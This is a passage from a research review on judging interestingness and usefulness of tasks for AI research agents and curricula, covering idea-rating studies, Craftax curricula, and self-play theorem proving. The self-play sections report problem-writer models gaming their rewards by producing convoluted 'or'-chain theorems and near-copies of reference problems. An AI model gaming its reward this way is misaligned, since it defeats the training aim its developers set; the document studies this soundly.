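In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked this by having researchers carry out ideas from an earlier study of theirs. In that study, experts had scored proposals without knowing whether they came from people or from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models and were meant to take no more than three months to carry out.

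Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from topics they had chosen. Nineteen received a human's idea and 24 received a model's. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

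| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers rated the model's ideas above the human ideas on every measure before the work was done and below them afterwards, although the final differences aren't statistically significant when each project counts once. The model's ideas lost more of their initial scores than the human ideas did, and this difference is significant on all four measures. Stricter reviewing can't easily explain it, because the human ideas faced the same reviewers and kept most of their scores. Reviewers also found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas.

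Excitement is the closest of the four to interestingness, since its scale runs from "not interesting at all" to work that would transform the field. Excitement scores fell by 1.76 points for the model's ideas and rose slightly for the human ones.

Si and colleagues attributed the shift mainly to what reviewers could see. Without results, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that the experiments might just as well yield no insight. Nearly all reviewers of the finished papers considered how well the method had performed, and many noticed missing comparisons or high costs that reviewers of the ideas had overlooked.

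A smaller cause was that some of the model's studies were too expensive to run as proposed. A reviewer liked one idea because native speakers of several languages would rate the outputs. The researcher who carried it out had to use a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped a human evaluation from six of the model's ideas, but the results hold when those six ideas are excluded.

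### Why early ratings make a weak standard

The order of the ideas changed along with the average ratings, which makes early ratings less useful for choosing among ideas. The correlation between excitement ratings before and after the work was −0.32 for the model's ideas and 0.21 for the human ideas. The correlations for novelty, effectiveness and overall quality were all between −0.1 and 0.2.

These figures are imprecise. For the model's ideas, a 95% interval for the excitement correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.09, so the negative value may be due to chance. Each idea also had only a handful of reviewers, and noisy ratings push correlations towards zero. Still, the study found no evidence that the early scores identified the better projects.

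A language model that reproduced the reviewers' early excitement scores exactly would get a perfect score on an agreement test. It would also rate the model-generated ideas above the human ones, a preference the reviewers no longer held once they had seen the results, and it would be nearly useless for predicting which projects they would find exciting when finished. Any agreement test that uses first impressions as a proxy for what an agent will gain has the same weakness.

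An idea can be worth trying and still fail, so reviewers who found it exciting at the start weren't necessarily wrong. But the study shows that their excitement was a poor predictor of the scores given after the work was done, which is a problem if a system uses early ratings to decide what to work on. The later scores are also opinions, though better informed ones.

### Comparing models with what researchers did next

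Another way to avoid first impressions is to look at the research people chose to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six language models write proposals from the literature of four research areas as it stood at the end of 2025. They compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

For each document, a language model extracted the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A judge model then checked which of these parts matched between a paper and the most similar proposals. Rare matches counted for more. If a fraction $p$ of the human papers matched another human paper on some part, a match on that part got a weight of $-\log_2 p$. In machine-learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach, so the weights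 are about 1.8 and 4.6.

On average, the agents' proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. For the literature they cited, the figure was 26%. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals raised the match only slightly.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find a community's directions but miss the concrete approaches it takes. Some groups of agents came close to human coverage of broad task and method labels. But in the more specific comparison of problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of two models with published details, produced matches at only 4% to 18% of the human rate, depending on the area and the instructions. Its agents therefore differed from researchers in which specific problems they studied as well as how they studied them, and an interestingness score would usually influence the choice of problem.

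The human rate is a demanding comparison for the agents because a researcher who published in August 2026 could respond to events since January, as could others in the field, while the agents could draw on nothing later than 2025. Doing something different from other researchers can also show good taste.

To check for that, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers assess 192 proposals and papers without telling them the source of each. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The largest gap was in expected success, where the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no paper scored 47 on expected success, and those that matched one scored 54, so the unmatched proposals didn't look like overlooked opportunities.

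But Si and colleagues found early judgments like expected success unreliable, and nobody has carried out the proposals. The comparison also favours the papers, since researchers tend to publish projects that worked. Reviewers recognised 86% of the proposals as machine-written, so any prejudice against such writing could have affected their scores.

Models whose proposals matched more human ideas didn't get higher ratings from reviewers either. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's matched among the fewest and received the highest ratings, with an overall score of 47, almost as high as the papers' score.

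### Scoring the choice of experiments by results

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) judged models by the results of their research instead of by ratings. They gave models eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data or predicting human preferences, and scored each solution numerically. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so a model couldn't do better just by programming well. Each run had 40 hours on one graphics processor.

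Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt on each problem as the human baseline. Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The coding agent and hardware are fixed, so the measure resembles a learning test, with hours of computation in place of an agent's practice.

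Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

This success didn't depend on novel ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final solutions. It found no entirely new components in them, and the experts' solutions had none either. The more efficient runs mostly combined known methods, while the weaker ones mostly adjusted the settings of a standard method. A filter that favoured the most original proposals could have rejected the experiments that worked.

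The models could also predict results to some extent. Given a planned experiment and the scores of earlier ones from the same run, the best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. The models had recent results to build on, unlike the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study, who rated untested ideas.

Results and ratings can give very different impressions of a model. Claude Opus 5 was close to chance at predicting safety researchers' preferences in *TASTE*, but its multiplier on four of the problems in *TasteVal* was 1.12, about level with the best experts. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the tests cover different fields and choosing the next experiment isn't the same as judging a whole proposal. But they do show that poor agreement with experts doesn't prove a model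 makes poor research decisions.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, however, so their test leaves out the decision about which problems are worth solving. It also relies on a clear score. When they hid the scoring method on those four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop isn't statistically significant with so few problems. The experts could see the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who also had to decide what counted as progress.

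## Choosing tasks by what they are expected to teach: two studies from 2026

*TasteVal* scored a model's choice of experiments by their results. Two other studies from 2026 had a language model predict whether practising one task would help an agent with another. This is close to asking whether the task is interesting, but the answer can be checked. Both studies also used these predictions in training agents, so they include learning tests.

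### Downstream potential and feasibility

In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel start from a weakness of learning progress. Always practising the task that improves fastest is the best policy only if all tasks matter equally, practising one doesn't affect the others, and practice now doesn't change what later practice can achieve. The last two conditions clearly fail in Craftax. An agent that can make a pickaxe can begin to learn mining, but its success rate at making pickaxes doesn't reflect that benefit.

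The researchers used Gemini 3.7 Flash to estimate the missing value for 256 Craftax goals. Before training began, they gave it a long description of the game and the learner and asked, for every ordered pair of goals, whether learning the first would improve performance on the second or make later practice on it more productive. They cautioned the model that neither similar wording nor the order of steps in the game determines the answer. The world resets after each episode, so the agent loses any wood it has gathered and keeps only what it has learned. They repeated the questions five times with the goals in different orders, and used the share of "yes" answers as the strength of the link between two goals.

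A task's *downstream potential* adds up its predicted benefits for other tasks:

$$D(m)=\sum_{t\neq m} w(t)\,\max_{\text{routes }m\to t}\left[0.3^{k}\,C_1\cdots C_k\right]$$

Here $w(t)$ is the importance of task $t$, $k$ is the number of links in a route from $m$ to $t$ (at most two), and $C_1$ to $C_k$ are the strengths of those links. Each link multiplies the benefit by 0.3, so indirect benefits count for less. The sum leaves out tasks that the agent already completes at least 90% of the time.

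The curriculum then scores each task by

$$\sqrt{|\text{LP}(m)|}\;\left[\tilde w(m)+\tilde D(m)\right]$$

where LP is learning progress, measured here as the slope of a line through recent success rates. The tildes mark values rescaled to comparable sizes. A task therefore gets a high score if the agent is making progress on it and the task either matters in itself or should help with others.

In an invented example, the only goal that matters is holding 64 wood, which the agent has never done. Gemini links 32 wood to 64 wood in all five repeats, 8 wood to 32 wood in four, and 8 wood directly to 64 wood in one. The downstream potential of 32 wood is 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. For 8 wood, the direct route gives 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, and the route through 32 wood gives 0.09 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.072. The larger value counts, so 8 wood scores 0.072. Seeing a cow has no links and scores zero.

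Suppose learning progress is 0.04 for 8 wood, 0.01 for 32 wood and 0.09 for seeing a cow. Sampling tasks in proportion to the square root of learning progress alone gives half of the practice to seeing a cow and a sixth to 32 wood. Including downstream potential gives 68% of the practice to 32 wood, 32% to 8 wood and none to seeing a cow.

Learning progress can't distinguish between tasks that the agent has always failed, so Gemini also judged each goal's *feasibility*. It either labeled the goal as one that a beginner could start learning at once or named one to three other goals that the agent should master first. The feasibility estimate is the agent's average success rate on those other goals, weighted by how often Gemini named them. If Gemini always names 32 wood as the one goal to master before 64 wood, and the agent gets 32 wood half the time, the feasibility of 64 wood is 0.5.

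The full method allocates 80% of practice by the progress score and 10% uniformly. The last 10% goes to tasks with success rates of 5% or less, weighted by feasibility and the same two measures of value. The method queries Gemini only before training, but the weights change during training because they also depend on the agent's success rates.

### Results in Craftax

Pappalardo and colleagues first trained agents towards one target at a time, for about 1.5 billion steps with five random seeds. One comparison used absolute learning progress, the same method without either of Gemini's estimates. Another trained agents only on the target. The table gives mean final success rates in percent.

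| Target | Full method | Absolute learning progress | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a furnace | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the Dungeon | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| Hold 64 wood | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Defeat a skeleton | 67 | Similar, but reached later | 0 |

Practising only the target task failed every time, presumably because there was no reward to learn from. Uniform sampling also ended with no success on the furnace or wood tasks.

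The comparison was unfair to the learning-progress curriculum because only the target task had any importance. Until the agent made progress on the target, the curriculum could not prioritize among the other 255 tasks and sampled them equally. The researchers therefore reran it with half of the total importance spread across the other tasks. The agent learned to defeat skeletons faster than before, but still more slowly than with the full method. It got worse at reaching the Dungeon and still failed completely on the wood and furnace tasks. Gemini's estimates therefore helped even in this fairer comparison.

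Downstream potential accounted for most of the improvement. Adding it alone gave better results than learning progress on all four targets, and every method without it ended with zero success on wood and the furnace. Adding feasibility often led to earlier success, but it delayed success on the furnace, and the early gains didn't reliably last.

The sizes of the gains are uncertain. On the Dungeon, the five runs had a standard deviation of 27 points, which gives a 95% interval for the mean from roughly 11% to 77%. Limiting routes to one link cut the final Dungeon success rate to 16%, and allowing three links gave 54%. The choice of targets also slightly favoured the new method. The researchers tested each candidate target with one run of each of five methods and kept only those on which at least one method succeeded. They dropped two candidates, seeing an orc soldier and obtaining a stone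 sword. No method without downstream potential ever finished above zero on wood or the furnace, so those two targets qualified because the new method had succeeded on them. The researchers also included the trial runs in the final averages.

In a second experiment, all 256 tasks counted equally. Both the full method and absolute learning progress beat uniform sampling and a curriculum of intermediate difficulty. For an agent limited to the game's basic actions, Gemini's estimates sped up early learning a little but made no difference by the end, when mean success was about 13%.

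The estimates helped more when the agent could also use behaviour it had learned for another goal as a subroutine of up to 32 steps. In that setting, mean success across the tasks was 31.3%, against 25.5% with learning progress alone, and the share of goals with any success rose from 31.6% to 41.3%. One likely reason is that downstream potential matters only if an agent can transfer what it learns, and subroutines make transfer much easier. So the same kind of judgment can be more or less useful depending on the learner, as with OMNI's synonyms.

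### The missing check on transfer

Each link is a prediction about transfer, so experimenters could test it. They could take copies of a partly trained agent, give some practice at holding 32 wood and others an equal amount of unrelated practice, then compare how quickly the two groups learn to hold 64. They couldn't test all 65,280 ordered pairs of goals, but a few hundred would show whether more transfer occurs across strong links than weak ones.

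Pappalardo and colleagues report no such check. They describe the rule for combining links as a heuristic and don't interpret its scores as probabilities or expected gains. The method also leaves out harmful effects, such as the forgetting that Kanitscheider and colleagues saw in Minecraft.

Their closest control shuffled the goals' names in the graph of links, so the links kept their number and strength but connected the wrong goals. Shuffling removed only part of the gain, but it should have removed all of it if Gemini's knowledge of the game were the only source.

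In the shuffled runs that succeeded on the Dungeon and the furnace, the graph happened to assign high downstream potential to a useful earlier step, such as obtaining a wooden pickaxe. Pappalardo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates errors. Because a curriculum can do well with a mostly wrong graph, the full method's success is only weak evidence that Gemini's individual predictions were right.

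### A solver, a problem writer and a guide

The second study replaces the fixed list of tasks with problems that a language model writes. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical theorems written in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. Many of the theorems were too hard for the model to prove at first, so ordinary reinforcement learning gave the model no reward for them. The researchers used *self-play*, in which one model writes practice problems for another.

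Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, have separate roles.

1. The *problem writer* receives a theorem that the system hasn't yet proved and writes an easier one that should help with it.
2. The *solver* makes eight attempts at each original and each new problem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of the problems that it solves no more than half the time.
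3. The *guide* scores each new problem, and the writer trains to produce problems that earn a high reward.

The writer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded. The reward is zero if every attempt failed or the problem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. Without the guide, the writer would be rewarded for difficulty alone.

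The guide's prompt doesn't ask whether a problem is interesting. It asks for a relevance rating from 0 to 5, where 5 means that proving the new problem would make the target dramatically easier. It also asks whether any of the premises are unnecessary, and how complex the conclusion is on a scale from 0 to 4. The score is

$$\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})$$

with redundancy equal to 1 if there are unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to zero. The table applies the formula to three invented problems with no unnecessary premises.

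| Problem | Relevance | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful step with a simple conclusion | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| The same step buried in a long chain of alternatives | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A tidy but unrelated theorem | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A theorem can earn up to 3 of the 8 possible points for tidiness alone, so an unrelated theorem can bring the writer a larger reward than a useful step. If the solver proves the unrelated theorem in one of eight attempts, the writer's reward is 4 × 0.875, or 3.5. If it proves the useful step in five of eight, the reward is 7 × 0.375, or about 2.6.

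### Removing the guide

Bailey and colleagues ran the system for up to 200 rounds and counted the theorems it had proved at least once. They also fitted an S-shaped curve to each count to estimate the share of theorems the system would eventually prove with unlimited computation. The table compares the full system with versions that lack one or more parts.

| Version | What the writer's prompt requests | Guide's score used | Estimated ceiling or result |
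|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | An easier problem that helps with a named theorem | Yes | 67.1% |
| No guide | The same | No | 65.5% |
| Untrained writer | The same | No | Worse than "no guide", better than the solver alone |
| No target | An "interesting and mathematically meaningful" theorem | No | No better than the solver alone |
| Solver alone | – | – | About 60% |

The full system did substantially better than the solver alone. It also eventually proved more of the theorems than a model nearly a hundred times larger that had four attempts at each, though the system's smaller model had trained on these theorems for many rounds.

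The guide accounts for only 1.6 of the roughly 7 points between the full system and the solver alone. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 points, so the difference between two such ceilings has a standard error of also about 1.6 points. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, which is some evidence that the guide helps, but the points on a running total aren't independent. Bailey and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds.

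There is much clearer evidence that the guide changed the problems themselves. Without it, more than 80% of the new problems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the new problems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. One target concerned the side lengths of a triangle. Late in training, the guided writer produced a related problem that assumed an order for the sides, a sensible first case to prove. The unguided writer produced a convoluted string of alternatives from the same target.

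Such problems probably earned a high reward because proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one part. The solver has to find the part it can prove, so it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, as the difficulty reward requires. The unguided system produced far more problems that the solver could train on, yet it proved fewer of the original theorems. Ranking the two versions by the number of practice problems solved would therefore have put the weaker one first.

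The result depended partly on the rubric, not only on the model's judgment. Bailey and colleagues wrote the rubric after a long trial run, in which they looked for flaws in the generated problems and changed the prompt to penalise them. Its complexity scale mentions chains of "or". A short program that rejected long conclusions with several alternatives might have prevented the same collapse, but they didn't make that comparison. They also didn't test separately whether relevance ratings helped, or whether problems rated 5 led to more proofs than those rated 2.

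As the solver got closer to proving a target, it also trained on more of the problems the guide had written for that target. This is consistent with the guide's problems being useful, but a solver that was improving generally would also solve both the target and the easier related problems more often, even if neither helped with the other.

The guide's score affects only the writer, so a degenerate problem still enters the solver's training if the solver can prove it at a suitable rate. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to try using a judge as a filter as well. In its experiments on predicting the output of Python programs, a filter that admitted only programs with a repeatable output kept training stable under every reward tried. Accuracy started at about 14%, then rose to between 67% and 71% with the filter and fell below 1% without it. That filter checks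 only whether a task has a definite answer. In Bailey and colleagues' system, Lean already guarantees that a proof is correct, and a pointless theorem with a valid proof would pass, so a filter there would need to judge usefulness.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, respond to the same collapse without using a judge's score. They model theorems as a connected network and have the writer increase the diversity of its problems across that network.

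### Estimating usefulness from the solver

A later study used the same theorems and the same starting model, and replaced the guide's opinion with a calculation. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares two gradients, which are the directions in which training on a problem would shift the solver's weights. If $g$ is the gradient for a new problem and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for a reference problem, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the new one reduces the solver's error on the reference by about

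$$\eta\; g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

The writer's reward is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so a problem scores well if learning it moves the solver in a similar direction to learning the reference. In this version, the writer works from theorems the solver has already proved, and each theorem's proof serves as the reference.

A calculated score was as easy to exploit as a judged one. The best match for a reference problem is the problem itself, so the writer learned to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, which falls as the new problem shares more words and symbols with the original. They ran each version once and compared the results with those from a single run that rewarded difficulty alone.

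| Writer's reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Theorems proved, relative to difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Gradient match | 71% | +3.1 |
| Gradient match × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

The last column is an average over rounds 15 to 115. The order makes sense, since a reward for being different gives the writer no reason to be useful. But the largest difference is under 1% of the 3,323 theorems, and single runs could easily vary by that much. After 150 rounds, the combined reward had led to 2,031 proofs and difficulty alone to 2,010. The combined reward did reach 2,010 with 40% less computing time. *CompassPlay* also plots a version with Bailey and colleagues' guide but gives no count for it, so it isn't clear that the calculated score works better than the judged one.

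Usefulness can also be measured directly. A method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the writer for the improvement. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for a coding task, where each step required 16 extra training runs. It used 109 hours of graphics-processor time and finished at 42% accuracy, below the untrained model's 47%. The gradient method finished at 59% after 95 hours. All 64 problems in a group received the same reward, so the writer got little information about which problems had helped. This was one run of a rebuilt version with several changes, so it is weak evidence of how well SOAR can perform, but it does show that a direct measurement of usefulness can still be too coarse to train the writer well.

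### Usefulness instead of interest

An experiment can test a model's prediction that practising 32 wood will help with 64, but it can't test the model's claim that 32 wood is boring until "boring" is defined. Choosing tasks by interestingness can also lead to the opposite curriculum from choosing them by what they are expected to teach. OMNI's filter for numerical repeats would probably have removed almost all practice at 16 and 32 wood. In the most successful run towards 64 wood, the curriculum with downstream potential spent much of its time on those amounts. Nobody ran OMNI on this target, but its filter seems unlikely to have helped.

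Bailey and colleagues' results allow a nearly direct comparison of the two questions. In both the "no guide" and "no target" versions, they rewarded the writer only for difficulty. They asked it for help with a named theorem in the "no guide" version and for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics in the "no target" version. The "no guide" version raised the estimated ceiling by more than five points over the solver alone, while the "no target" version didn't raise it.

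The comparison has two limits. The first version also gave the writer thousands of different theorems to start from, while the second reused one fixed prompt, so some of the benefit may come from variety. Interestingness appeared only as an instruction to the writer, and nobody scored the results for it, so a model of interestingness has yet to be tested as the guide.

Judging tasks by their usefulness requires someone to decide what the practice is for. *HERAKLES* (2025) argues that open-ended agents must keep meeting new and more complex goals, which a fixed set-up can't provide. Zhang and colleagues turned to interestingness for the same reason, since it can be used to rank a task before anyone knows what the task will lead to. Bailey and colleagues' guide needs a target theorem to rank tasks, and it would give a lower score to a problem that opened a new area of mathematics but had no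 bearing on that theorem.

Downstream potential is more flexible. Gemini's links cover all pairs of goals, so researchers can switch to another target on the list by changing the importance weights, without new prompts. But the method worked less well with vaguer aims. When Pappalardo and colleagues moved half of the importance from the target to the other tasks, the full method's success on wood and the furnace fell substantially. When they gave all 256 tasks equal importance, the nearest they came to having no target, only the agent with subroutines kept a lasting advantage.

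Fixed judgments may also go out of date. Bailey and colleagues expect harder theorems to require a guide that keeps learning, and suggest training it on which problems were soon followed by a proof of their target. The guide's relevance rating would then be a prediction that the system checks as it runs. Similarly, the agent in *MAGELLAN* already learns during training to predict how fast it will improve on each goal, and its predictions extend to related goals as the set of goals changes. But these predictions cover only progress on the goal itself, so they would not identify a dull task that makes a later one possible.

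## What each study took as the truth about interestingness

Nobody can mark a verdict of "interesting" right or wrong without first choosing a standard, and the main experiments chose very different ones.

| Study | Items scored | What counted as the truth | Main comparison | Did an agent learn from the scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tasks in a game, a grid world and a kitchen | The researchers' own rule, then the number of tasks learned | Uniform sampling, learning progress, an oracle | Yes |
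| Faldor and colleagues | Robot tasks that a model wrote | Another verdict from a model, plus tasks solved | The same system without the request for interesting tasks | Yes |
| *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* | Links between goals in Craftax | Success on a fixed set of goals | Uniform sampling, learning progress, intermediate difficulty | Yes |
| Bailey and colleagues | Practice theorems | Original theorems proved | The same system without the guide | Yes |
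| *Intelligent Go-Explore* | Saved states in games | Whether the search succeeded | Random choices | No, the model's weights stayed fixed |
| *A Matter of Interest* | Mathematics problems | Ratings by people with college mathematics | Agreement between halves of the panel | No |
| Abdullahu and Grabner | Photographs | The majority of five crowdworkers | Comment counts, a beauty score | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Messages in English lessons | Ratings by three second-language speakers | Random guesses | No |
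| Collins and colleagues | New board games | How much fun about 20 people expected | A simple simulation | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Hypotheses about data | Ratings by people with postgraduate degrees | Bayesian surprise | No, but the scores steered a search |
| Schopf and Färber | Research ideas | Grades derived from peer reviews | Other models | No |
| Si and colleagues | Research ideas | Expert reviews before and after the work | Ideas from people | No |
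| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choices of experiment | Measured results | The best human expert | No |

Four of these studies trained agents on the scores but did not have people rate how interesting the tasks were. The other nine trained no agents. So no study in the table tested the scores against both human ratings and agents' learning gains on the same items.

Faldor and colleagues had 50 people watch the robot attempt its tasks. If they had also asked how interesting each task was, they would have had interest ratings for tasks that agents had trained on. They would also have needed to include some tasks that the model had rejected, because ratings of approved tasks alone can't show whether the rejections were right.

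In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, 175 people and several language models repeatedly chose one of six goals and picked ingredients to reach it, then took a test. A learner that kept choosing a goal it had already mastered would have a perfect record during the learning phase and then fail the test. The experiment therefore records both what each learner chose and what it gained from those choices. But each model chose goals for itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's judgment would help a different kind of agent.

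### Whose ratings, and which summary of them

The human raters in the table include crowdworkers, mathematics enthusiasts and research scientists, who may disagree about what is interesting, so their ratings may not give a single standard for a system meant to model human interest. People within a group can also differ in what interests them. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra and colleagues calculated how closely each participant's interest ratings followed that person's difficulty ratings. The average $R^2$ was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Each person rated only ten problems, so chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 0.24, but some people probably do enjoy difficulty more than others.

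An average can hide such differences completely. For example, beginners might rate a problem about fractions 80 and one about abstract algebra 20, while experts give the opposite ratings. With equal numbers of beginners and experts, both problems would average 50, and a curriculum based on the averages would treat them as equally interesting, although every rater strongly preferred one of them. An agent is also at a particular level, so the ratings of people at a similar level would probably be a better guide to what it should practise.

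Mishra and colleagues raise the same question. They suggest that a model used for teaching should suit the learner's level, and that a model choosing problems for research might have to meet a higher standard. Their raters included neither beginners nor professional mathematicians.

Matching the whole spread of people's ratings would preserve their disagreement, and pooling several models helps with this. Mishra and colleagues chose pools using some of the problems and tested them on the rest. The average distance from people's ratings was 9.13, almost the same as the best pool's 9.07, so the pool's success doesn't appear to be luck. But a curriculum still has to pick a task, and knowing how people disagree doesn't determine whose preference the curriculum should follow.

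### An older test from data mining

Researchers in data mining, the search for useful patterns in databases, faced a similar problem twenty years earlier. Their programs found thousands of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this outcome", far more than anyone could read. Accuracy was a poor way to choose among them because a very accurate rule can be obvious, such as "if the patient is pregnant, the patient is female". Researchers therefore proposed dozens of formulas for how interesting a rule was, usually without showing the rules to anyone.

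*Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis* (Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues, 2004) compared about 40 such formulas with a user's interest, defined as what a person really feels about a rule. That feeling depends on the person's knowledge, their experience and the rules they have just evaluated.

Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005), in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, extended the comparison from one data set to eight, covering subjects such as intensive care, university admissions and the census. They followed the same procedure for each.

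1. Five algorithms searched the data and found between 232 and 20,253 rules.
2. Eleven formulas each ranked all the rules, and the researchers averaged the rankings.
3. The researchers took nine rules, three each from the top, middle and bottom of the average ranking.
4. One person who knew the data scored each rule 1 if it was already known, 2 if it added a little, and 3 if it was truly new.
5. The researchers calculated the correlation between each formula's ranking and the person's scores. A perfect formula would get −1, because the most interesting rule has the lowest rank number.

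A correlation of −0.6 or stronger counted as a success. The formulas succeeded in 31 of 88 cases, or 35%, and no formula was clearly best. Of the 31 successes, 26 came from three data sets, all about university students. In each of the other five data sets, only one of the eleven formulas succeeded, usually a different one.

Outside the student data, the formulas succeeded in 5 of 55 cases, or 9%. That is not much better than luck, since with nine rules, a formula unrelated to the person's interest would reach −0.6 about 4% of the time. One of the five successes was a perfect −1, but it was based on only two rules, so the formula only had to put them in the right order.

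Choosing rules from opposite ends of a ranking should have helped the formulas, because such rules ought to be easy to tell apart. But with only one person per data set, it is impossible to tell a bad formula from an unusual user.

The formula with the worst average result measured surprise. It favoured rules based on attributes that are usually poor predictors, on the theory that users already know the good ones. It should have had an advantage, because the top score on the human scale meant new knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues' search ended similarly two decades later, when people found the hypotheses that surprised them most no more interesting than the others.

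The results support Zhang and colleagues' view that a fixed formula doesn't reliably predict human interest, but they don't show that a language model would have done better on the same rules. Carvalho and colleagues measured only whether a rule interested its user, not whether the user made better decisions after reading it.

### Learning as the standard

Counting the tasks an agent learns avoids having to choose raters, but experimenters still have to decide what "learned" means. Zhang and colleagues treated a task as learned when its success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in the kitchen. In BabyAI, OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned compared with learning progress alone. The average success rate over all tasks, which needs no threshold, rose by only about a quarter, from 0.59% to 0.75%. OMNI did better on both measures, but the size of its advantage depended heavily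 on which one was used.

In May 2026, Herrmann and Schmidhuber argued for a more general standard, *compression progress*, which Schmidhuber had introduced in the 2000s. It is the number of bits a system saves when it finds a shorter description of its data. The description includes both the system's model and the details the model doesn't explain, so a system can't make progress by memorising everything in a larger model.

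For example, suppose a string of 1,000 bits alternates between 0 and 1. A system that stores every bit needs 1,000 bits. If it finds the pattern and replaces the string with a 50-bit program that prints it, it has made 950 bits of progress. The results of 1,000 coin tosses allow no progress because they have no pattern, and the alternating string allows no more once the system knows its pattern. By this standard, neither the random television channel that trapped curious agents nor a task that an agent has already mastered is interesting.

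Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt it will generalise. OMNI in effect predicts what a person would want to learn next, but a machine learns differently and has different knowledge, so it may learn more from something else. A language model also has no special insight into what it could compress further. In fields people have not explored, it may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

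A system can measure its compression progress on a task only after trying to learn it, but building a curriculum requires choosing tasks beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore argue that a useful interestingness score must predict progress. Training a second model to make these predictions is hard because a task's value changes as the system learns, each measurement may require a full round of training, and it is difficult to tell which items in a large batch caused an improvement.

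### Predicting the next breakthrough

Herrmann and Schmidhuber analysed how far past progress can predict future progress. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ in at most $r$ steps. The string $x$ combines the new object with what the system already knows, because a new object can also reveal a shorter description of old knowledge. As $r$ grows, slower but shorter programs become usable, so $K^r(x)$ falls in a series of drops, each of which is a breakthrough in compression.

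Suppose the last observed drop was at $\hat m$ and the system has searched as far as $t$ without finding another. Under two standard assumptions about which strings are likely to occur, the probability of any further drop is about

$$2^{-(t-\hat m)+O(\log \hat n)}$$

where $\hat n$ is the length of the original string. The expected further progress shrinks at the same rate. Apart from the logarithmic term, the probability halves with each extra unit of stagnation and falls to about a thousandth after ten. The logarithmic term is an error margin. For a string of 1,000 bits, $\log_2 \hat n$ is already about 10, so the formula says little until the stagnation is much longer than that.

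The units are bits of complexity, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert to running time with the busy beaver function, the longest time that any program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any computable function, so an experimenter can't use the theorem to decide how many hours to spend on a task before giving up.

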